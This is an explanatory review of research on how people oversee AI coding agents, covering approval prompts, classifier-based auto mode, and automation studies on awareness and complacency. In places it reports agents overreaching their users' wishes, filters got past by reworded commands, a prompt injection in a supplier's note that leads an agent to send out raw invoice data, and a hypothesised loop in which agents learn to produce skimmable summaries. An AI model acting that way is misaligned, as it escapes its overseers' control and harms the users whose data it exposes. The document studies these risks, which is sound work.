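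They judged that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information for an informed decision. Some reports involved both problems. Failures of the AI model contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding software, such as filters that a reworded command could get past, contributed to 218.

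In the larger group of cases, nobody was reviewing at all. Zhong and colleagues argue that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to turn them off. This is plausible, but a report that a user had turned prompts off does not by itself establish why. The collection also contains only failures and potential failures, so it cannot show how often prompts prevented damage or whether damage is more common with or without them. Zhong and colleagues were also arguing for a file system they had built, which lets people review an agent's changes all at once at the end.

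*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang et al., 2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial agents show the raw command on a single line. Richer displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, accompany file edits and plans. People therefore get the least information in the requests they see most often. This probably also encourages inattention, since people have little reason to keep reading uninformative prompts.

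### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command in a permission prompt. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

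Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with an AI classifier that blocks actions it labels dangerous. The table shows what happened to the 1,053 commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

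The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A catch rate of 13.6% also makes approval requests a poor use of time. In the earlier example, where one command in 200 is harmful and the damage takes an hour to repair, each request would take 15 seconds to answer and save an average of about 2.4 seconds of repair work.

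The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but a decline within the session can account for only a small part of the misses. If the testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874. They were already missing most of the dangerous commands near the start, perhaps because they brought habits from their everyday work, could not tell what the commands would do, or did not much care.

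The last possibility is serious because the testers' own code was not at stake. Someone who approves deleting everything in a temporary test environment loses nothing, while refusing may only delay the end of a paid session. The 13.6% may therefore understate how well people protect their own projects. Asking about each action is also not always the weakest safeguard. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that, in a simulated day of agent work, asking each time blocked more overreach than rules users had written in advance.

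Differences between testers could also explain the decline over a session. Anthropic compared commands that appeared early with commands that appeared late, and not every tester reached 50 prompts. Testers who approve everything instantly get through prompts faster than those who read them, so the late group could contain more careless testers even if no individual's attention declined. Randomly assigning the position of the dangerous command would not fully solve this, because only testers with long sessions can receive it late. A stronger test would compare early and late catch rates among people who answered the same number of prompts.

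Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment in the article announcing auto mode as the new default for most subscribers. The choice of commands may also have favored the classifier, since Anthropic designed it to block clearly dangerous actions, and real mistakes are often subtler. In March, Anthropic had tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Still, a catch rate of 83% on real cases is not far below 89%, and the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

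Anthropic compares the classifier with typical users and does not say that it beats careful ones. In March the company wrote that people who check every action carefully would arguably be worse off with auto mode, and in August it still advised them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's article, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed that constant confirmation does not keep people safe but pointed out that the classifier would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

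These objections make 13.6% a doubtful estimate for programmers working on their own code. They do less to weaken the broader finding that asking for approval does not ensure review. In the experiment, 910 people who knew they were being evaluated approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged.

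### What approval rates can show

Companies can collect approval rates from ordinary use, without planting dangerous commands. Anthropic reported in a March article that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in an August article that they approved 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, but takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

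The approval rate alone cannot show this. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who refuses every dangerous command and no others, approves 99.9% of prompts. Someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. In general,

approval rate = 1 − π*h* − (1 − π)*f*,

where π is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *h* is the catch rate, and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the person refuses. If π is 0.001, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Almost everything else depends on how often people refuse harmless commands.

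With these numbers, users who approve 97% of prompts refuse 3%, which is 30 times as many as the perfect reviewer would. At least 2.9 of those 3 percentage points must be harmless commands, perhaps refused because they were pointless or the agent was on the wrong track. Users with this approval rate could be catching every dangerous command or none.

The rise from 93% to 97% is equally ambiguous. Users may have grown more fatigued, or agents may have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of people answering prompts may also have changed, since some users had moved to auto mode.

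The figure for plans is more informative because it shows that Claude Code users do not approve everything. But a plan is easier to understand than a shell command, and users have more reasons to reject it. They may turn down a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem or because a simpler approach exists. Careful reviewers would therefore also reject more plans than commands, so the contrast is consistent with reflexive approval but does not prove it.

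Users' settings are better evidence that prompts are a burden, since changing them takes deliberate effort. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which allows almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users' catch rate is zero for commands that run without a prompt, however carefully they might have reviewed them.

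### What developers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default, though respondents could give more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think this figure is probably too low because people were reporting on themselves.

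Interviewees gave familiarity, time pressure and the number of requests as reasons for reviewing less carefully. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. One interviewee, however, had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

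People also seem to ration their attention. In the survey, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This could work well if they can recognise the important requests at a glance. A programmer could sensibly skim thirty-nine requests to list files and then study the one to delete a database, but would find the deletion harder to spot inside an innocent-looking script.

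How carefully people review also depends on where the agent is working. About 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, and some interviewees pay less attention when the agent runs in an isolated environment where it can do little damage. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers were less careful than they would have been with their own code.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that a run of approvals is weak evidence that users want an agent to act without asking in future, because people approve familiar requests out of tiredness or haste. Software that learns from its users and treats every approval as a preference could turn a tired programmer's lapses into permanent rules.

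A larger survey suggests that developers who review code carefully can still be inattentive to approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. For at least one type, 64% said they did so often. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, not significantly different from 67% among the rest. Reviewing the finished code cannot fully make up for this, because some of the commands that an agent runs while producing it have effects that never appear in the code.

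Developers who made a habit of inspecting line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparisons help by giving developers something concrete to check, though these developers may just be more careful people.

Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many requests they approved. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving most types of action without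 close review more often than other developers did. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior and cannot establish causes, but it gives little reason to expect that warning people about accidents will, by itself, make them review repeated requests more carefully.

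## How the approver's role narrows awareness

A programmer can read every approval request and judge each one sensibly, yet still have little idea of what the agent is doing. Each request covers only one action, and the programmer can approve or reject it without knowing how it fits with earlier actions or what will follow. Even a programmer whose attention never flagged could lack this wider understanding, so approval fatigue does not explain it.

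### Ten reasonable steps

Suppose the programmer asks the coding agent to fix the payment tests and adds that customers' data must stay inside the company. Over the next hour the agent makes ten approval requests.

| Step | Request | Why it looks reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the log of the failed tests | The agent has to find the fault |
| 2 | List the test data files | The log mentions an outdated refund record |
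| 3 | Connect to a copy of the payments database | The agent cannot damage live records there |
| 4 | Fetch 200 recent refunds | Examples will show the current format |
| 5 | Save them in a temporary folder | Temporary files are routine |
| 6 | Write a script to convert them into test data | The tests need a particular format |
| 7 | Run the script | The programmer has just seen it |
| 8 | Run the tests | They pass |
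| 9 | Record the changes as "update refund test data" | The description is accurate |
| 10 | Upload the changes to the shared code repository | Finished work normally goes there |

An outside contractor can read the repository, so the details of 200 customers have now left the company. Only step 10 breaks the programmer's rule, and its approval request shows only an ordinary upload command. To know to refuse it, the programmer would have to remember that the upload includes the file from step 7, which the script made from the records fetched in step 4. The programmer has gone back to the design document six times since step 4.

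*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorization failure. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the file name is unremarkable.

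Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In two-thirds of the unsafe requests, the violation depended on earlier steps. Twenty people saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests and answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly. Another twenty also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. They approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests and got 77% of the questions right.

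The better-informed group also worked harder. Their median decision took 39 seconds, compared with 16 in the other group, and their average workload rating was 44 out of 100, compared with 27. More information therefore raised both workload and understanding, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which one must fall as the other rises. The groups were small and the analysis was exploratory. Everyone also answered the same number of requests, so the experiment did not test the effect of asking more often.

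Some developers deal with fragmentation by agreeing on a plan first and referring back to it. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) did this at each step, using a detailed plan. A plan helps the programmer see what a command is for, but all ten steps above would fit a plan to refresh the test data, run the tests and upload the result.

A refusal, like an approval, may apply to only one step of a task. If the programmer refuses step 4, the agent may look for the same records in an old backup. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify whether they are refusing a single action or ruling out a whole approach.

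### Attention follows the agent

Watching an agent can also make a person pay less attention to what the agent ignores. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this attentional tunnelling in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using agents that click and type on websites. They built 16 mock shopping, social media and video websites, each containing one dark pattern, a design that manipulates the user, such as a box already ticked to share personal data.

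Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others by watching recordings of it. Letting a recording play counted as approval and skipping it counted as disagreement, which is closer to management by exception than to management by consent.

Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks where they supervised the agent and 59% of those they did alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent selected or the tab it opened. One accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then went back to the website and thought they might be too small.

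The difference is modest, about 12 tasks out of 176, and is based on what people said they noticed. A recording also shows mainly what the agent looked at, so the format may have narrowed people's view as much as their attention did. The interviews make tunnelling plausible, but the experiment does not establish its size.

Supervision nevertheless helped people avoid the traps. Tang and colleagues say avoidance improved in 14 of the 16 tasks, but by the rates they list, it improved in ten, stayed the same in four and got worse in two. Avoidance of the ticked boxes rose from 33% to 80%. People often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without identifying the trap. Supervisors can therefore avoid more traps even when they are less aware of them.

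Supervision was also mentally demanding. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices. This evidence of cognitive load comes from interviews, not from a workload scale or a secondary task. When the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action. A rare request can evidently focus attention usefully, though only on the action it concerns.

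During longer tasks, people may stop following the agent's actions and watch only for signs of success. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes users who kept prompting and approving while checking only whether the agent had finished or the application ran. Some did this deliberately on low-stakes work, while others realised only afterwards how little they had checked.

### Starting from the agent's answer

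Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgment to stay close to the first answer they see. Suppose the agent proposes to replace outdated test data. The programmer checks whether the data are outdated, finds that they are, and approves. The proposal led them to a question they could answer correctly without finding the fault. If they had started from the error log, they might first have suspected last week's change to the refund code.

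*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own. That research is about advice on decisions, so it probably applies to an agent's diagnosis of a fault. It applies less obviously to a request to list a folder's contents, because the programmer would have had no opinion to begin with.

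Proposals can also be hard to judge because the approver must predict what the machine will do. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 airline pilots fly eight descents in which the automation needed their consent. In each descent, either the air traffic controller's instruction contained incompatible goals or the automation would carry it out wrongly. Pilots often missed these conflicts and let the proposed action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at catching faults in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and missed these faults most often when it did more than they expected.

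Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting its behaviour. In terms of situation awareness, this was largely a failure of projection. The experiment shows that consent can fail, but it did not test whether letting the automation act first is safer.

*Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. But authority over automation does not guarantee that a pilot can foresee what it will do, and about 78% said automation had surprised them at some point. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short or workload was high. Pilots in the experiment were also most likely to miss a conflict under time pressure.

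### Weaker memory for approved work

People who write code choose its structure, try it and correct their mistakes, which gives them something to remember. Approving an agent's code involves less of this work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject the changes. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

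The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory, such as which functions it contained or what would happen if a particular line changed. Students who used the agent had finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on these questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how well each student's game worked.

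*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller effect. Each of 35 participants wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third task. The researchers then planted errors in all three pieces of code. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with the chatbot, and 67% in code they had never seen. They said they had spotted 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot code.

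So people who work with AI know their code less well than if they had written it, but better than a stranger would. The practical drawback was small in this study. Using the chatbot saved an average of ten minutes of programming and added 30 seconds to the search for errors. These were very short programs, though, and several participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the task. Someone who approves an agent's commands may also do less of the thinking than a chatbot user, who has to write prompts and fit the answers into the program.

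### Relying on the agent's own account

A supervisor who has not followed the work has to reconstruct it from whatever information is available, and much of that comes from the agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. Of the 17, 12 worked at the same technology company as the researchers, who had struggled to recruit elsewhere.

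The developers rarely watched agents work. They put effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, but took shortcuts in the review. One shortcut was to assume the agent had followed its plan, which Dhanorkar and colleagues report for five participants. One of the five looked at the plan and the final result and did not care what happened in between.

Developers in the same interviews also gave reasons to doubt that agents keep to their plans. Another of those five had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. A sixth developer said that agents sometimes went off on a tangent. Even an agent that kept to its plan could do harm if the plan left out something important, as the ten steps did.

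Developers also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed the agent's explanations for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent in areas they knew little about. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another checked that the agent's changes matched the reasons it had given for them, and a third had the agent draw a diagram of its changes. These checks can expose contradictions but may miss something the agent consistently omits. For example, the description "update refund test data" in the ten steps is true but leaves out where the data came from.

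Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary because there was more material than anyone could review. Their study does not show how common the shortcuts are among developers generally, or how often they let mistakes through. The participants mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to leave them unwatched. At least one participant read and approved every line when working on serious software. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and 99 survey responses, likewise found that experienced developers planned carefully and supervised agents closely, though they did not always read the code.

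### Does a busier supervisor know less?

Frequent requests can make a supervisor busier, as happened in the drone experiments. Being busier may in turn reduce the supervisor's awareness, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task for space-station operations. Awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, but the pattern varied widely between people. The researchers measured workload with ratings and a secondary task. Half of the participants showed a link between awareness and only one of these measures, and 30% showed no link with either, which leaves about a fifth who showed a link with both. A designer therefore could not safely infer a particular supervisor's awareness from their workload.

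Two other experiments found different relationships between workload and awareness. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* found that, among 30 participants, those who reported higher workload answered comprehension questions less accurately. The study grouped participants by these self-reports, so those who found the task hard may simply have been worse at it. *Characterizing cognitive workload during simulated surface extravehicular activity with integrated virtual reality* found that awareness during a simulated spacewalk started higher under high workload and then fell more steeply. Participants under high workload were also more likely to report unexpected ice crystals.

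Some apparent losses of awareness come mainly from how the questionnaire is scored. *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty* gave pilots in a flight simulator the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which takes their rating of understanding and subtracts the amount by which demand exceeds available attention. The average score fell from 21.19 on easy flights to 17.76 on difficult ones. Ratings of demand rose by 4.39 points and ratings of available attention by 1.33, which together account for 3.06 of the 3.43 points lost. The pilots' ratings of their own understanding did not change significantly.

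Hardly any research measures awareness directly while varying the number of approval requests. Wu and colleagues suggest testing the hypothesis that people review less closely as requests increase. A rough comparison among Balepur and colleagues' students favours more frequent approval. Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who let edits through by simply sending the next prompt averaged 62%. These groups had only seven and six students, who chose how to review, and the more careful group already knew more about web programming. A proper test would randomly assign people to approve the same work in many small requests or a few large ones, then stop the task and ask what the agent had done and would do next.

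### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the harm also builds up over time. Supervising an agent requires attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the work, and they think prolonged use of AI weakens all three because people get less practice. The supervisor becomes worse at noticing mistakes and less able to take over, just as more capable agents take on harder tasks.

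Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop, though they do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent. If a developer trains an agent partly on whether users approve its actions, and a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, that approval counts as a success in training. Without anyone intending it, later versions of the agent could then produce more confident summaries that are easier to skim, and users would examine them even less.

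Research on agents gives some support to their claims about how people behave now. Developers do use the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe, and some said they struggled to understand code they had not written. One who wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, first spent a long time working out the agent's code. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 named the erosion of their understanding of their code as a leading worry.

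The claim that supervisors lose skills they already have rests largely on analogy. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*, which argued that operators of automated systems get too little practice to take over when the automation fails. They also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed weaker brain connectivity. Neither source tested whether people could still do the work themselves after months of supervising agents.

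Experiments with programmers mostly test whether people learn new skills while using AI. Oertel and colleagues summarise one by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they delegated the coding. Another experiment, with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension. Failing to learn a library is a drawback for a beginner, but it doesn't show that an expert forgets how to program.

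Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate the results a search engine returns, but must authorise an agent's actions as the work unfolds. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, though it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better tools will be enough, because people seldom study explanations closely and can anchor on them. In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants understood more when they had more evidence, but the sessions lasted about 20 minutes, too short to show any gradual loss of skill.

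The slogan also attributes effects to oversight that the evidence mostly links to delegation. A programmer who approves all forty commands and one who lets the agent run alone have both stopped writing the code, but the one who approves at least sees some of the work. Loss of skill is therefore a reason to keep practising without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but not a reason to let the agent act without asking.

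## How awareness fades when the machine acts alone

Letting the agent act without asking also reduces the programmer's awareness of its work, which makes it harder to take over when the agent fails. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Suppose the programmer turns approval requests off, and for a week the agent repairs failing tests overnight without trouble. On the eighth night it starts to change how the payment database stores refunds, meets an error it cannot resolve and stops halfway. By morning customers are seeing wrong balances. The programmer has to finish or undo a change they have never looked at, in code they last read a week ago, while complaints come in.

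In a 2000 presentation, Endsley split the problem into detecting that something has failed and then working out what state the system is in. Detection is especially hard when the machine is doing exactly what it was set to do. Endsley's examples include the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

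### Watching less

People tend to check a machine less once they rely on it, which researchers call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured it in 1993 with a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for faults. They were supposed to notice and step in when the routine missed one. The routine caught a constant share of faults, either high or low, for some participants. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

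After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability caught about 33% of its misses, compared with about 82% for people whose routine varied in reliability. The constant reliability seems to have caused the difference, which is a problem for designers because they usually aim for steady performance.

The difference disappeared when participants had no steering or fuel to attend to. They then caught most of the misses whichever routine they had, so they could see the faults but had been attending to the other tasks. Doing so is often reasonable. The programmer let the agent run alone to free up time for writing a design document, and checking on it every two minutes would defeat the purpose. The National Academies call this the multitasking effect: people automate a task partly to free themselves for other work, so automation both allows and encourages them to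 look away.

In driving, automation's effect on awareness depends largely on how drivers use the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of the field, reports that automation can improve drivers' awareness if they are motivated or told to look out for things around them, but that drivers who take up something unrelated to driving become less aware than people driving by hand. Results for partially automated cars are less consistent. According to Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), some studies find a marked increase in glances away from the road and others do not.

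### Watching without deciding

People can lose awareness even when they have nothing else to do, so distraction does not fully explain the loss. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave participants a single navigation task and the help of an expert system, an older form of AI that applies stored rules. The study compared five levels of automation: participants decided alone, decided with the system's advice, let the system act once they consented, let it act unless they vetoed, or left everything to it. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

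People who had left everything to the system had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked by hand. These losses were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Participants' answers to the awareness questions showed that they still perceived the basic facts but had poorer comprehension of the situation.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route has to compare the alternatives and work out why one is better, but a person watching the system choose can see the answer without doing either. Similarly, a programmer who reads the agent's log may learn that it edited three files but not why it needed to.

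The person also gets less feedback. A programmer who runs the tests by hand sees the warnings and notices when one test takes longer than it did yesterday. An agent that retries until everything succeeds may report only that the tests pass. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes the knowledge that people controlling an industrial process keep in their heads. It consists more of the results of earlier predictions and decisions than of current readings, and it takes time to build up, so someone who takes over suddenly has little of it.

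Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, expect AI agents to make these problems worse. Agents are opaque, they change as they accumulate memory, and they delegate work to other agents. This makes them harder to understand and leaves people less time to step in. Richard and colleagues infer this from how agents work and from documented testing practices. They did not test how well people can supervise agents and leave that to later research.

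### The irony and the conundrum

Bainbridge's central irony is that the more advanced an automated system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Designers automate what they can, so the operator is left with the cases the machine cannot handle. According to the National Academies' summary, the operator is also less likely to have kept the necessary manual skills, and taking over is likely to involve a high workload and require advanced thinking. The programmer's average workload over the week was therefore low despite one very bad morning.

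Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a related problem called the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know the critical information and be able to take over manually when they must. A system can become more automated through a higher level of automation, or by automating more functions, longer periods or longer sequences of steps. An agent that asks before every command could therefore still have this problem if its tasks grow from one hour to one week.

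A less reliable agent would not necessarily be safer. Suppose that turning off approval requests saves the programmer ten minutes of every hour, and that the agent fails badly once every 50 hours. The programmer then saves a little over eight hours between failures. Letting the agent run alone loses time overall only if the programmer's lack of awareness adds more than that to each repair. If the agent fails half as often, the break-even point rises to almost 17 hours. The greater reliability therefore leaves the programmer worse off only if it also makes each repair take more than twice as long.

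Endsley's conundrum isn't enough to determine whether that happens, because it describes the direction in which awareness changes but not how fast. The arithmetic also assumes that every failure can be repaired, but extra hours of work won't restore records that the agent deletes if they have no backup.

### Which part of the work to hand over

The effect on awareness also depends on what the machine takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber divided a simulated control task into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned these jobs to the person, the computer or both in different combinations. Thirty people worked under these arrangements, and the automation failed several times.

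Performance improved most when the computer implemented the chosen option, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been implementing the options themselves recovered worse. When the computer selected the option, workload was lower and awareness was higher, although performance improved only slightly. When people and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone.

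This result counts against any simple rule that more automation means less awareness, and against the idea that consent keeps a person in the loop. A programmer who approves a command makes the decision, but the agent still carries it out, and in this experiment handing over the implementation hurt recovery. The analogy is loose, since implementing an option in a fast-moving simulation takes more skill than pressing Enter to run a command. It fits better where the implementation is difficult, such as writing the code.

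### The lumberjack effect

Individual experiments on this subject are small and often disagree. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, in fields such as air traffic control, process control and drone supervision. They counted a system as more automated if it did more at a given stage of the task or also took over later stages. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers used rankings.

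For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, between the degree of automation and each result. Tau compares the conditions two at a time. It is +1 if the more automated condition always has the higher score, −1 if it always has the lower score, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. They counted conditions as tied if their scores did not differ significantly.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
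|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Main task by hand, after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation was associated with better performance and somewhat lower workload while the machine worked, but with lower awareness and worse performance once it broke down. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect because a taller tree has farther to fall.

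In these experiments, lower automation tended to go with higher workload but better awareness. This supports only half of the claim that low autonomy raises workload and erodes awareness. Most of the experiments varied how much of the task people did themselves, not how often a machine asked their permission, so they are weaker evidence for the value of approving a machine's actions than for the value of doing the work.

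Results also varied a lot among the experiments behind these averages. Awareness fell with automation in five of the 11 experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two, including Endsley and Kaber's. One of the four that showed no effect, Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, was so small that it could hardly have detected one. Workload ratings fell in six experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

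The statistical tests were also lenient because they were one-sided, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values and leave only the improvement in routine performance significant at the usual 5% threshold. The awareness measure is also partly circular, because it counts some errors, such as following the machine's wrong advice, as lost awareness. The loss of awareness is therefore a plausible tendency supported by some good experiments, but its size is very uncertain.

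#### A boundary between analysis and action

The pooled results suggested that the harm is greatest when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. The proposed explanation is that people remember and understand a situation better when they have to choose the action themselves.

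If that is right, approval requests come too late to help much. A coding agent that proposes a command has already chosen the action, so it has crossed the boundary before the programmer sees anything. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the team that pooled the results, so −0.90 is not a dependable estimate. The idea does fit what happens when students approve an agent's code instead of writing their own, and it deserves more tests.

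### The nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning are the main critics of the lumberjack effect. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reports a nuclear experiment in which eight crews of licensed operators tested a reactor's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure. The procedure did none, some or all of the work, depending on the condition, and during each test a relief valve stayed open when it should have closed. Awareness rose with automation, while workload did not fall as expected and performance after a failure was no worse.

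Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued in reply, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the experiment tested the wrong failure. The valve broke, but the computerised procedure went on working. A good aid might well help people manage a broken valve, and an aid that does more might help them more. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives wrong instructions. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be a server crash that the agent caused, rather than one it helps the programmer handle.

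Skraaning and Jamieson later challenged such narrow definitions in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), using three aviation incidents that do not fit them. Their objection is reasonable, because in real accidents it is often unclear where the automation ends and the rest of the system begins. For example, an aid can work as designed but still mislead people because a sensor is faulty. Under a broader definition, the valve failure is relevant, but it is still not the kind of failure that the pooled experiments studied, so both sets of results can be true.

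The measure of awareness is harder to defend. The operators rated how important various plant readings were at the end of each scenario. Wickens and colleagues object that an experienced operator could answer from general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing that the valve is open. Asking at the end also gives operators time to work out what happened, so a crew that was confused for ten minutes could still score well.

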